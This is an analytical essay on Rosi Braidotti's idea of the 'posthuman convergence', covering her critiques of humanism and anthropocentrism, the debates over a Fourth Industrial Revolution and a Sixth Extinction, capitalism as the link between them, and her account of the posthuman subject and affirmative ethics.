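# Rosi Braidotti's "posthuman convergence" of the Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Sixth Extinction

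## Humanism, posthumanism and the book Posthuman Knowledge

The philosopher Rosi Braidotti calls the present condition of the world the "posthuman convergence". She sets out the idea in *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019), a book about what becomes of the human subject, of knowledge and of the university humanities once "the human" stops being an obvious category. "Convergence" refers to two historical processes that now run at the same time: the merging of AI, robotics and biotechnology in a Fourth Industrial Revolution, and the human-caused loss of species known as the Sixth Extinction. The term is more than a description of simultaneous events because it also refers to the meeting of two lines of criticism, one directed at a European ideal of "Man" and the other at the belief that humans rank above everything else.

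Braidotti was born in Italy, grew up in Australia, studied at the Sorbonne and went to Utrecht University in 1988 as its founding professor of women's studies. In *Posthuman, All Too Human*, her Tanner Lectures at Yale, Braidotti (2017) names three teachers from her Paris years: Michel Foucault, who announced the "death of Man", the feminist philosopher Luce Irigaray, and Gilles Deleuze, who wrote several of his best-known books with the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. An earlier influence is Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher she calls her favourite. She takes from him monism, the doctrine that there is only one kind of stuff, so that mind and body, or humans and the rest of the world, are not opposites. She adds that this matter organises itself and is in some sense intelligent. Someone who starts from one continuous matter will distrust a sharp line around the human before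 looking at any particular case.

### The two targets

Braidotti uses "humanism" to mean a particular European ideal of the human, which is more specific than the everyday sense of trusting reason, defending human rights and perhaps not being religious. *The Posthuman* (Braidotti, 2013) opens with the remark that not everyone can claim always to have been human, or to be only that. The first chapter traces the ideal back to Protagoras, the Greek thinker for whom man was the measure of all things, and takes as its emblem Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man, the naked figure with outstretched limbs inside a circle and a square. For Braidotti, the drawing represents the belief that humans can use reason to perfect themselves almost without limit, that reason moves history forward, and that Europe is the home of reason.

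The man in the drawing is white and able-bodied. Once he serves as the standard, being "different from" him comes to mean being "less than" him. The humanism that Braidotti attacks is the view that "Man", in practice a European, male and rational ideal, is the universal measure of the human. She sorts those treated as inferior to this ideal into sexualised others (women), racialised others (colonised peoples above all) and naturalised others (animals, the environment, the earth).

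Braidotti admits that her view of humanism is mixed. In *The Posthuman* she declares herself "none too fond of Humanism", but names freedom as her favourite humanist ideal and credits the tradition with solidarity, equality and respect for science. She cannot separate the good in humanism from the bad, because individualism breeds egotism and self-determination can turn into domination. She also grants that there have been many humanisms and that she objects essentially to one strand.

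A defender of humanism could use that last concession. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Braidotti discusses as an opponent, denies that humanism is in crisis and holds that universal values protect democracy and human dignity. Braidotti's historical examples do not refute Nussbaum. The Tanner Lectures cite Olympe de Gouges, who wrote a declaration of the rights of woman in 1791, and Toussaint L'Ouverture, who led the Haitian Revolution and tried to apply the principle of equality to slaves. Braidotti presents both as critics of humanist universalism, but they could equally be called humanists who wanted its principles applied to everyone. Braidotti is aware of this point and quotes the literary critic Edward Said on criticising humanism in the name of humanism.

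Braidotti also criticises anthropocentrism, the view that humans stand above all other species and things and may treat themselves as the centre of value and knowledge. This criticism concerns *anthropos*, the human species, rather than Man the European gentleman. She argues that European philosophy has mostly defined the human by what it is not. René Descartes, for example, distinguished it from animals, inert matter and programmed machines. *Posthumanes Wissen*, the German version of the 2019 book's opening, stresses that many cultures draw no such line. It cites the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, who describes Indigenous American cosmologies in which every species has a soul and appears to itself as human. If so, the division between human and non-human is a local habit, at least in the absolute form that Europeans gave it, though this does not by itself show that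 the habit is mistaken.

In *Transversal Posthumanities*, Braidotti (2019) defines posthumanism, in the narrow sense, as the critique of "Man" as the supposedly universal measure, and post-anthropocentrism as the critique of species hierarchy and of the claim that humans are exceptional. She insists that the two terms name "rather discrete and separate events", with different intellectual origins and social effects, although people use them interchangeably.

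### Why one critique does not bring the other with it

A person can reject "Man" without questioning the human species' place above other species, though the two critiques are easy to confuse because both seem to challenge the status of the human. Every adult could gain full civil rights, for instance, without any improvement in the lives of animals. Braidotti's own example is the first generation of academic "studies", which included women's studies, gay and lesbian studies, postcolonial studies and related fields. These fields showed that a supposedly neutral human was in fact a particular sort of man, and they spoke for the people he excluded. Their anthropocentrism, she writes, was "so intrinsic as to remain unthought-of".

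The reverse also happens, and Braidotti's example is the market. Biotechnology firms seek profit in seeds, bacteria, animals and human cells, with little regard for which species the material comes from. Braidotti argued in 2013 that this makes the economy post-anthropocentric "in its very structures, but not necessarily or automatically post-humanistic". It treats all species as raw material but still sells to the sovereign individual of the humanist tradition. In her book, Vitruvian Man appears on a Starbucks cup. Her second example is the philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that people and their devices are so entangled that even ethics is partly the work of the devices. This sounds posthuman, but on her reading Verbeek then applies a conventional humanist ethics to it.

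In the opening chapter of *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019), Braidotti warns that each critique must also help to dislodge the other's target, or new hierarchies and exclusions will follow. Suppose, to use an example that is not hers, that a conservation agency clears poor villagers out of a forest to save its elephants. The agency no longer assumes that human interests always come first, but it still acts on the idea that some humans count for less, which is the sort of result she has in mind.

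The critiques of humanism and anthropocentrism are a little less clearly separate than Braidotti's definitions suggest. Animals and the earth already appear among the "others" of humanist Man, so the critique of humanism includes the non-human from the start. In 2013 she wrote of a "necessary link" between critical posthumanism and the move beyond anthropocentrism, but by 2017 she described the two as "distinct genealogical lines rather than automatically linked". The statements are compatible if the first concerns what a consistent critic ought to do and the second how the critiques arose. The critiques do involve different disciplines. The critique of humanist Man came from philosophy, history and cultural studies, while the critique of species hierarchy also drew on earth science, genetics, robotics, primatology and animal rights. There is also an emotional difference. Braidotti (2016),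 in *Posthuman Critical Theory*, observes that disloyalty to one's species "is no easy matter", and that argument alone will not bring it about.

### Posthumanism is not transhumanism

Transhumanism is the programme of enhancing or surpassing human abilities through technology. It is often confused with Braidotti's posthumanism because both use the word "posthuman". Transhumanists usually mean a future being with powers that nobody has now. Braidotti cites the researchers around the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, who by her account looked forward to enhancement through links between brains and computer networks, and thought our species could not yet be called posthuman because computing power was still insufficient. She uses the word for the ordinary person of today, no longer described as a self-contained rational individual. The two sides disagree mainly about Man. Braidotti wants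 Man to stop serving as the standard, while transhumanists, as she reads them, keep the rational individual of the Enlightenment, more or less equate this individual with a brain, and propose an upgrade.

She calls her position critical posthumanism, a label Herbrechter (2024) also uses for a first volume of essays, *(Un)Learning to Be Human*. In 2013 Braidotti used it to distinguish herself from two groups besides the transhumanists. Nussbaum's "reactive" camp responds to new technology by reasserting humanist values. The "analytic" camp is science and technology studies, which Braidotti respects for describing how people and machines interact but faults for saying almost nothing about politics or about what a subject is.

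### From the 2013 book to the 2019 book

*The Posthuman* asks four questions: what the posthuman is, what new forms of subjectivity it supports, what forms of inhumanity it produces, and what it does to the humanities. The book gives the two critiques a chapter each, "Life beyond the Self" and "Life beyond the Species". It already contains much of the later thesis, though with different emphases. It describes the technologies that drive the economy as a convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, "the four horsemen of the posthuman apocalypse", and it presents climate change as a threat. One reviewer, Terranova, read the book as describing a convergence of three crises, those of the human species, of European humanism and of the humanities. This is a fair summary, but it does not quite match the formula Braidotti later settled on.

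Braidotti developed that formula over a few years. In the 2016 essay, she writes of the convergence of "anti-humanism" and "anti-anthropocentrism". In the Tanner Lectures, she changes both prefixes to "post-" and makes convergence part of her working definition of the posthuman. She tells the Yale audience that she means a historical condition and "not some future dystopia". She places this condition in the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which human activity measurably alters the planet, and mentions the Fourth Industrial Revolution more or less in passing. By 2019, she pairs the Fourth Industrial Revolution with the Sixth Extinction and frames her argument around the two.

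In *Posthuman Knowledge*, Braidotti aims to sketch the subjects emerging under these conditions and to examine the scholarship they produce within and across disciplines. Chapter one maps the convergence as theory and as something people feel. Chapter two discusses what counts as a posthuman subject, and chapter three what is distinctive about posthuman knowledge. Chapter four covers the knowledge economy and the "critical posthumanities" growing within it, new fields that study non-human things and cross departmental borders. Chapter five covers how posthuman thinking works in practice and how to assess it. Chapter six deals with affirmative ethics, her term for turning painful conditions into a shared capacity to act, and a short conclusion returns to the mood of the times. Throughout the introduction, Braidotti insists that the convergence is a complicated historical transition with risks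 and openings, and rejects the word "crisis".

*Posthuman Knowledge and the Critical Posthumanities* is a separate book by Braidotti, not a revised edition of her 2019 monograph *Posthuman Knowledge*. Harvard Design Press and Sternberg Press published the 80-page paperback as the twelfth title in a series based on events at Harvard's Graduate School of Design. It grew out of a guest lecture, also called *Posthuman Knowledge*, that Braidotti gave there on 12 March 2019. Sternberg Press dates the book to December 2024, while Braidotti's website dates it to 2025 and lists it simply as *Posthuman Knowledge*. The lecture starts from the same convergence and the same pair of critiques as the monograph, so the paperback can serve as a short introduction to the argument.

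### "Are you a robot?"

The monograph opens with a website that asks visitors to prove they are human before it lets them in. For Braidotti, this banal request shows that the point of reference has shifted from the human to the algorithmic culture of computer networks, and that the human has become questionable. She returns to the example at the end of the introduction and answers that she is not a robot, though some of her best friends are.

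The example is weak evidence that nobody knows any longer what a human is. Screening out bots only makes sense if people and programs differ and a test can tell them apart, so the example relies on the old distinction. The change is that a person must now satisfy a piece of software to get into a site. This reversal fits Braidotti's more modest general point that "human" has always been a status with privileges attached, which some people had to prove while others simply had it.

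The example also introduces her claim that "the posthuman" is "both a historical marker of our condition and a theoretical figuration", an English wording that the sociologist Simon Susen (2022) quotes in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*. As a historical marker, the term identifies the present as the time when the two critiques have met while advanced technology and mass extinction put pressure on everyone. A figuration is closer to an image that one thinks with. Braidotti also calls the posthuman a "navigational tool" and a "working hypothesis" about the kind of subjects that people are becoming, and she attaches everyday questions to it: am I a robot, will I survive, can I afford this?

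The Tanner Lectures help explain why Braidotti wants both. She describes the present there as both a record of what people are ceasing to be and the seed of what they are becoming. A description of current facts could capture the first half at best. For the second, she needs a concept that helps people notice possibilities and try them out, which is a demanding role for one word.

Braidotti uses the posthuman both as a historical marker and as a tool, which can make her position hard to criticise. The marker would be false if humanism were in good shape or if the two processes had little to do with each other, whereas a tool can only be more or less useful. Braidotti does not always make clear which use she is defending, so a critic who disputes the history may be told that the posthuman is a working hypothesis, and one who finds the tool vague may be told that the posthuman condition already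 exists. Her claim about the Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Sixth Extinction is historical, so facts about technology, species and the economy can count against it.

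## The convergence of the Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Sixth Extinction

Braidotti takes the names of both processes from other writers. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, set out the idea of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2015. He counted three earlier revolutions, based on steam, electricity and electronics, and argued that a fourth had begun because technologies were now fusing. Braidotti follows him closely, listing robotics, AI, nanotechnology, biotechnology and the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections), whose merging blurs the boundaries between the digital, the physical and the biological.

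The journalist Elizabeth Kolbert popularised the term "Sixth Extinction" in her 2014 book *The Sixth Extinction*. Palaeontologists recognise five episodes in the Earth's past when a large share of all species vanished, and Kolbert's title suggests that humans are now causing a sixth. Braidotti uses the term in Kolbert's sense. She compares people today to sailors between Scylla and Charybdis, with algorithms on one side and environmental destruction on the other.

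### Two meanings of "convergence"

In *Transversal Posthumanities*, published in autumn 2019, Braidotti first defines the posthuman predicament as the convergence of two critiques, posthumanism and post-anthropocentrism. On the next page she describes the Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Sixth Extinction and refers to "the convergence of these contradictory phenomena". She now uses the word for two historical processes instead of two arguments, but does not point out the change. She had already used the historical sense that March, when she told the Harvard Graduate School of Design that people had to survive the meeting of the two processes. *'We' May Be in This Together, but We Are Not All Human* (Braidotti, 2020) gives the plainest definition, describing the posthuman convergence as "the intersection of two concurrent but contradictory phenomena" and naming the same pair.

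The 2020 abstract also links the two senses by treating the critiques as a response to events. The historical processes set off ethical dilemmas, emotional disturbance and new lines of inquiry, which Braidotti sums up as the converging critiques. This cannot be quite right as history, because feminist and anticolonial writers attacked "Man" decades before Schwab's essay. It is more defensible to say that the two processes make both critiques urgent at once. For example, though Braidotti does not use this case, someone who studies a hiring algorithm has to ask which people its designers treated as the normal case and what happens to the idea that only humans can judge.

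Braidotti has since used the term more loosely. In *The Transversal (Post)Humanities in the 21st Century*, an essay from the first year of Covid, she describes the convergence as a sense of emergency crossing with a sense of hope, which is closer to a mood than a process. In January 2025 she told an interviewer for Academia Europaea's *Radicalism, legacy, and the future of the Humanities* that it is where the digital, the technological and the social "intersect in a divisive manner". The term is still in use. Her 2026 CV lists *Posthuman Convergences*, a 2025 volume she edited with Goda Klumbyte and Emily Jones.

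### The argument in five steps

Braidotti does not number her premises. The following reconstruction keeps close to the opening of *Posthuman Knowledge*:

1. Advanced technologies are merging, and this blurs the boundaries between the digital, the physical and the biological.
2. Human activity is causing a mass extinction of species.
3. The two processes are parallel accelerations that partly mirror each other, and advanced capitalism drives both.
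4. Neither the universal idea of "Man" nor the belief in human exceptionalism can make sense of this change or show people how to cope with it.
5. People therefore need a new idea of the subject and new ways of producing knowledge.

Braidotti's case for linking the Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Sixth Extinction depends mostly on her claim about capitalism. Without it, they are two very large problems in the same century, and specialists could go on treating them separately. She qualifies the claim, saying that the accelerations mirror each other only "to a certain degree" and that the convergence is not a linear process. Her claims about technology, extinction and capitalism are the ones that ordinary evidence can support or weaken.

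### Is there a fourth revolution?

The education scholar Ian Moll, who works in South Africa, has argued in several papers since 2021 that there is no Fourth Industrial Revolution. Moll says that the technologies Schwab lists continue the digital revolution of the twentieth century, and that the phrase is mainly an ideology that suits powerful economic interests. Schwab's 2015 essay had anticipated the first of these objections, citing the speed of change, its scope and its effect on whole systems as reasons to count a new revolution. These are differences of degree, so the dispute is partly about how much change counts as a revolution.

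Braidotti's argument does not depend on this being a fourth revolution. Even if Moll is right that it is only a late stage of the third, technologies may still be merging and boundaries blurring. The charge of ideology is more awkward for her. She criticizes advanced capitalism but takes her name for the age from the founder of the Davos meetings, and that name suggests a wave of technology that arrives by itself and to which everyone else must adapt.

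When her book came out in 2019, AI was one item on a list of five technologies. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it has dominated the discussion, and general-purpose models now write text and software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of this supports Braidotti. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the folded shapes of proteins, is an especially clear case of digital technology merging with biology, and it won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But the internet of things and nanotechnology have not had a comparable rise, and AI seems to be spreading into the other technologies rather than merging with them on equal terms.

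Braidotti's own recent remarks concern AI in general more than chatbots or other generative systems. In the Academia Europaea interview, she says that AI almost epitomises technological progress and places it alongside environmental degradation, social division and inequality. She praises the European Union for regulating AI. She also wants scholars to work out the carbon footprint of digital technology and to ask "whether we really need these systems", though her example there is cryptocurrency. An Italian interview from June 2024, which she lists under *Interviews* on her website, has a more positive headline about algorithmic optimism and the prediction that technology will set us free. Editors usually write headlines, so this one is weak evidence of her views.

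Other posthumanists seem to have been less cautious about AI than Braidotti, who asks for an environmental audit. *Humanism strikes back?*, an article from December 2025, observes that posthumanist scholars embraced AI for its potential to destabilise humanist ideas, and questions that initial enthusiasm.

### Is there a sixth mass extinction?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that humans are driving species extinct. They disagree about whether the losses amount to a mass extinction and whether they are speeding up.

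The main recent sceptics of a sixth mass extinction are John Wiens of the University of Arizona and Kristen Saban, now at Harvard. Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* reports that Wiens judges current losses against the five known mass extinctions, each of which removed at least 75% of species. The two biologists examined more than 22,000 plant and animal genera (groups of closely related species) that the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed. ScienceBlog's *The Sixth Mass Extinction Hasn’t Started Yet* reports that they found 102 of these genera, fewer than 0.5%, had disappeared since 1500.

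In October 2025 Saban and Wiens published a second analysis, of extinction rates. They examined 912 documented extinctions over 500 years (*What a new analysis of extinction data tells us*, 2025). Losses surged through the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and then declined, and rates for vertebrates, arthropods and plants have generally slowed over the past century. The slowdown matters because earlier warnings had projected the past 500 years into the future and assumed rapid acceleration (Stolte, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, 2025). Saban and Wiens also think the past is a poor guide to future extinctions, because recent extinctions were mostly of molluscs and four-limbed vertebrates on islands, usually in connection with invasive species. Most known species are mainland plants and arthropods, which are usually threatened by habitat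 loss.

Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich have defended the sixth-extinction thesis. They argued in a 2023 study that whole genera of four-limbed vertebrates were rapidly disappearing. In a CNN story carried by KVIA, they say that species and genera are vanishing much faster than at any other time in the last million years, and that the trend affects everything from vertebrates to microbes. Saban and Wiens reply that four-limbed vertebrates make up only about 2% of species. The exchange has been sharp, and Wiens and Saban (2025) titled one paper *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*.

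The two sides are partly measuring different things, since Ceballos and Ehrlich stress the rate of loss while Wiens stresses the total, and both can have a point. If genera kept disappearing at the average pace since 1500, 102 every five centuries, three quarters of the 22,000 would be gone in roughly 80,000 years. The loss so far is far from a mass extinction, but 80,000 years is a short time in geology. The count also misses species that die out before anyone has described them. A good deal of damage can also occur while the number of extinctions falls. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) stresses that populations are shrinking and ecosystems are becoming more alike, even where the last members of a species survive.

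Braidotti's argument requires the human-caused loss of life to be severe and accelerating, but it doesn't have to reach the 75% threshold. For extinctions, the claim of acceleration is now the weakest part of the case.

Braidotti avoids the difficulty, probably without meaning to, by treating several processes as one. In 2019 she described environmental devastation and faster climate change together as "also known as the Anthropocene, or the Sixth Extinction". In the 2020 abstract, the Sixth Extinction is likewise another name for the climate emergency. But climate change is a shift in temperature and weather caused mostly by greenhouse gases, extinction is the end of a species from any cause, and the Anthropocene is a proposed period of time. Extinction can happen without climate change, as when rats from a ship wipe out a bird species on an island. The environmental acceleration in *Posthuman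 Knowledge* is in fact that of climate change, for which the evidence is much stronger, so the thesis would be safer if she had named climate change as the second process.

Braidotti makes a related mistake in a footnote in the same book, where she writes that the International Commission on Stratigraphy rejected the Anthropocene in July 2018 in favour of the "Meghalayan". The Meghalayan is a subdivision of the current epoch, the Holocene, and geologists approved it separately. They voted down the formal proposal for an Anthropocene epoch in March 2024. "Anthropocene" remains useful as a loose description, which is mostly how she uses it.

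### Capitalism as the link

Braidotti argues that advanced capitalism profits from knowledge, above all from data about matter. For example (the example is not hers), a wristband that records its wearer's pulse turns a living process into information that a company can sell or use to train software. She goes further and says that the real capital today is living matter's capacity to organise itself. A firm that can read and edit a cell's code can use that capacity. On this account, the technologies merge because combining them is profitable, and competition speeds up the process.

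In Braidotti's account, the market damages the environment because it uses up whatever can be sold, regardless of species. She borrows the scientist Tim Flannery's phrase "future eater" for a system that destroys the conditions it depends on. She also discusses the philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, who wrote after the Fukushima nuclear accident that ecological, technological and military systems are connected because they all depend on capital. Money and data move quickly around the world while wages stagnate and borders stop migrants, and Braidotti regards this mixture of speed and blockage as part of how the system works.

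Braidotti's claim about advanced capitalism offers a plausible mechanism for part of what she wants to explain, but the timing is a problem. If extinctions peaked around a century ago, an economy of data and genetic codes, which is a few decades old, cannot have caused the peak. Colonial trade and farming are more likely causes. Braidotti could reply that these belong to an earlier stage of capitalism, but that would make her claim much broader than one about *advanced* capitalism. Markets also did not cause all the damage. Soviet planners, for example, drained most of the Aral Sea to grow cotton.

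The argument also has a conceptual problem. In *Transversal Posthumanities*, Braidotti writes that cognitive capitalism is "also known as" platform capitalism and then calls it "this Fourth Industrial Revolution". If advanced capitalism and the Fourth Industrial Revolution are the same thing, it makes little sense to say that the first drives the second. That leaves the simpler claim that a high-technology economy damages the living world, which is believable but less surprising.

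"Platform capitalism" is Nick Srnicek's term, and Braidotti disagrees with parts of his account. She shares his aim of correcting the system's injustices but thinks his *Platform Capitalism* is too traditionally Marxist, because it sets humans against their own technologies. In the book Srnicek wrote with Alex Williams, this opposition leads to the old socialist hope of a society in which machines free people from toil. Braidotti thinks this view overlooks that firms now exploit the genetic material of all living systems and that AI now drives technologies that correct themselves. She also objects that Srnicek leaves out the gap between an economy of finance and an economy of wages.

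Braidotti and Srnicek both treat data as a raw material that companies extract. Braidotti adds living matter, and she supports this with Melinda Cooper and Catherine Waldby's work on "clinical labour", meaning surrogate pregnancy, the sale of tissue, and taking part in drug trials. This badly paid bodily work is easy to overlook in an account of apps and platforms.

Clinical labour fits less well with Braidotti's accompanying prediction that the new economy will abolish human wage labour. She cites estimates that 30% of jobs in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, could be at risk by the early 2030s, but does not name a source for the figure. The introduction to her Harvard Graduate School of Design interview mentions a risk of automation leaving a third of American workers jobless "by 2013", presumably a misprint for 2030.

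Around 30% was a reasonable estimate and still is. In 2023 the OECD put 27% of employment in the occupations at highest risk of automation. But "at risk" means that machines could do much of the work, not that the jobs will disappear. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. This is evidence of harm to beginners, but not so far of the end of wage labour. AI has become much more capable since then, so the figure may well understate future effects.

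### What a data centre shows

Braidotti argues for joining the two processes on the practical ground that scholars study AI, the Anthropocene, the future of jobs and extinction separately, with little exchange between fields. She uses Covid to show what this separation misses. She holds that environmental degradation and the abuse of animals by global capital brought about the pandemic, which then made everyone more dependent on vaccines and the internet, and therefore on the technology that drives the same economy. Scientists still dispute how the virus first reached humans, so the first step in her account is less certain than she suggests. The rest is a good example of a loop in which damage to nature increases the demand for technology.

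AI data centres, which are not Braidotti's example, illustrate the loop in the other direction. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that a typical AI-focused data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and that the largest then under construction would use twenty times as much. Data centres worldwide consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of global electricity, and the agency expected the total to more than double by 2030.

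A labour economist who studies such a building will probably look at how its models affect office work, while an ecologist will ask about its power supply, cooling water and land. Each can do good work alone, but neither will easily see that the decision to train a larger model changes both sets of results. Someone who studies both can ask who gains from the model and who lives beside the power station, who may be mostly different people. This approach is close to the "ecological foot printing" that Braidotti asks for in the Academia Europaea interview.

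The same example shows where the link between the Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Sixth Extinction is weak. Engineers already add up the energy and water a product uses over its lifetime without a theory of the posthuman. The electricity figures also bear much more on climate change than on extinction, since no one can convert a terawatt-hour into a number of lost species. And if data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, most of the ecological crisis would continue without them. The two processes are linked, and the link is growing quickly, but these figures don't support a link as close as "mirrored accelerations" suggests.

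Braidotti rejects calls to abolish capitalism and technology, which she described to the Harvard Graduate School of Design as "20th-century romanticism". Following Deleuze and Guattari, she expects capitalism to adapt rather than collapse. Since nobody is going to give up their computer, she asks what room there is to negotiate. For a data centre, negotiation could lead to cleaner power, another site, or a refusal to build it.

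### One cause, or too many connections

In *What is Posthuman Epistemology?*, the sociologist and philosopher Gabriel Apata objects that in Braidotti's *Posthuman Knowledge*, racism, sexism, populism, colonialism, the excesses of neoliberal capitalism and ecological damage all "appear traceable to one single causal source: Western reason-based humanism". Religious belief, for instance, has also shaped how people treat women and foreigners, and a theory that concentrates on reason will leave that out.

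Braidotti's account of capitalism is a fair answer to part of this criticism. Firms that patent seeds or lay off workers do so for profit, and they don't need a philosophy of Man to want it. She also explicitly denies that there is a single cause, calling the unprecedented reach of technology the core of the predicament "but not its only cause". But she never says how much each factor explains. One might say on her behalf that humanism provides the ranking of lives, capitalism the motive and technology the means, but she does not set this out herself. Apata's point about religion remains valid in any case.

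A reviewer of her next book, *Posthuman Feminism* (2022), makes almost the opposite complaint. ArtReview's *Which Enlightenment Do You Prefer?* compares contemporary critical theory to a bad trip in which "everything is connected, but nothing means anything", and presents Braidotti's book as an example. More specifically, the reviewer objects that Braidotti gathers approved perspectives but offers little argument. For example, she says that binary oppositions serve power but doesn't explain why anyone should give up binaries as such.

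This criticism is understandable, but it is too harsh as a description of the convergence thesis. Braidotti sometimes names a mechanism that a critic can check, as she does with the pandemic and the sale of genetic data. But when she joins climate change, the Anthropocene and mass extinction with an "also known as", she doesn't explain how they are related.

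## The posthuman subject and the meaning of "we"

Braidotti concludes that people need a new idea of the subject. In philosophy, a subject is whoever thinks, acts and can answer for what they do. Modern European philosophers usually pictured a single human being in charge of his own thoughts, and courts and employers still mostly rely on that idea. Braidotti thinks it leaves out too much of what enables people to think and act.

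### What the subject consists of

She describes her alternative with several adjectives, which are easier to follow with an example. One example, which is not Braidotti's, is a woman with diabetes who wears an insulin pump linked to a glucose sensor.

The woman is *embodied* because she thinks with her whole body, and low blood sugar can muddle her judgement. Braidotti writes of "embodied brains and embrained bodies" to discourage the idea that a mind merely owns a body. The woman is also *embedded* because she lives in a particular place and period, and it matters whether a public health service pays for the pump or she does. Braidotti connects this with the feminist "politics of locations", which she credits to the poet Adrienne Rich. On this view, people should begin by accounting for where they stand geographically and historically.

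*Differential* means that two patients with the same pump may have very unequal lives. Braidotti does not want to overlook such inequalities, but she treats differences between beings as variations within one common matter, not as oppositions.

*Affective* here comes from Spinoza, for whom every body has a power to affect others and be affected by them, so it refers only partly to emotion. In *Anthropos Redux*, Braidotti points out that Spinoza classified all entities this way, including manufactured objects. The pump and the woman act on each other, whether or not emotion is involved.

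*Relational* is the most ambitious term. Braidotti defines subjectivity itself as "a structural relational capacity", meaning a being's particular power to extend towards others, whereas most people would say that a person exists first and then has relationships.

"Zoe/geo/techno" lists what those relations connect her to. Zoe, or life in general, includes her cells and the engineered microbes that produce her insulin. Geo covers the metals in the battery and the summer heat that can spoil the insulin. Techno covers the sensor and the software that sets the dose. The mixture varies with the activity. Braidotti describes the knowing subject of the digital humanities as "AI-mediated" and that of the environmental humanities as centred on earth, weather and water.

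She goes much further when she says that thinking and knowing occur throughout living matter and self-organising technological networks, which she concedes will strike humanities scholars as counterintuitive. The claim is less startling once she explains that by thinking she means working out, with others, sustainable ways of continuing to exist, which even yeast might do. But this partly changes the subject, because the philosophers she opposes were talking about reasoning and self-awareness.

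One can accept the convergence without adopting Braidotti's idea of the subject. The pump shows that a person's abilities can depend on things outside her, but not that those things are parts of her as a subject. If the pump fails, the woman comes to harm and the pump doesn't, which is a fairly good reason to distinguish them. Feminist philosophers who write about "relational autonomy" describe people as deeply dependent on one another and still keep the idea of the individual person. Braidotti's case is stronger as a warning about institutions that assume individuals are self-sufficient, since they tend to blame people for their circumstances and ignore what they depend on. That is a reason to revise the old idea of the subject, perhaps a lot.

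### Zoe-centred justice and affirmative ethics

Braidotti contrasts zoe with *bios*, the part of life that European thought reserved for humans. If humans are one form of zoe among many, limiting justice to humans looks arbitrary. She calls the alternative "zoe-centred justice", and Susen quotes her description of it as social, trans-species and transnational. In her 2020 essay for the journal *Ecocene*, Braidotti endorses the equal worth of all living entities.

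It is not obvious what this would require anyone to do. In the Tanner Lectures, Braidotti was dissatisfied with proposals to give "human" rights to every organism, because they keep the human as the model. Three years later she blamed the pandemic on an abuse of "the posthuman legal rights of non-human entities". The two positions are compatible if a river or a bat can have rights suited to what it is. New Zealand took a similar approach in 2017, when it made the Whanganui River a legal person with human guardians to speak for it. Equal worth is harder to apply when living things conflict. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic kills billions of bacteria to save one patient, and hardly anyone objects. Braidotti can say that organisms differ in ability, but using those differences to set priorities would bring back something like the species hierarchy she rejects.

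For Braidotti, rules and regulations belong to morality, while ethics examines power in two senses, which she names with Spinoza's Latin terms. *Potestas* is power that restricts or entraps, and *potentia* is power that enables, a being's capacity to act and to persist. The insulin pump can involve both, because it keeps the woman alive and may also send her data to a company she cannot question.

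Affirmative ethics is the practice of increasing potentia, including in people who have been hurt. Braidotti replaces good and evil with affirmation and negation. In her view, an injury is bad because it blocks people and makes them less able to connect with others. They recover by acknowledging the pain, understanding the conditions that produced it, and joining with others to build something different. For Braidotti, refusing those conditions therefore means saying both "I prefer not to" and "I desire otherwise".

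Braidotti denies that this is cheerfulness about suffering, and her writing on Covid supports her. In a second 2020 essay, for the *Journal of Bioethical Inquiry*, she says it would be "obscene and unethical" to theorise about the catastrophe while people were dying. She calls for mourning first, and only later tells readers that this is "a time to organize, not to agonize".

I would be less easy about her treatment of resentment, which she lists with envy and hatred among the passions that poison thought.

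The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that resentment is part of how people hold one another responsible. Someone who works through an injury too quickly may excuse the offender. Braidotti wants people to reject injustice, but her ethics offers more guidance on recovering from an injury than on blaming the person who caused it.

### Transhumanists, Latour and the neo-humanists

Braidotti disagrees with the transhumanists of the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until Oxford closed it in 2024, partly because she thinks they contradict themselves without noticing. In her view, they hope for radical enhancement but hold on to the Enlightenment idea of the rational individual.

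It isn't much of a contradiction, since people can want better memories and longer lives precisely because they value individual freedom. Her claim that the institute rejects the word "posthuman", for which she cites a 2003 text by Bostrom, is also hard to reconcile with his 2008 essay, "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up". The stronger part of her criticism still holds. If a person's abilities lie partly in a body, a place and a set of institutions, upgrading the brain alone may achieve less than its promoters expect.

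More recently, Braidotti has criticized Silicon Valley transhumanism as a dangerous threat to democracy, according to the description of an episode of the podcast Extrapolate with Rob Hof. That worry is about who owns the technology and what its owners want from it, and people can share it without accepting her theory of the subject.

Braidotti disagrees with Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science, for the opposite reason. Latour described microbes, machines and scientists alike as actors in networks, so he already accepted that non-humans matter. Braidotti objects that he and most other "techno-scientific posthumanists" do without a subject altogether. Her objection is practical. She writes that new ways of knowing don't arise by "spontaneous generation", because communities of scholars and activists have to work for them. A description of a network may leave out who is going to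 change it. Her demand for a subject is fair, though a little hard on Latour. In *Facing Gaia*, which she cites, he looks for a people he calls the "Earthbound", who would take the planet's side and who resemble the collective Braidotti hopes for.

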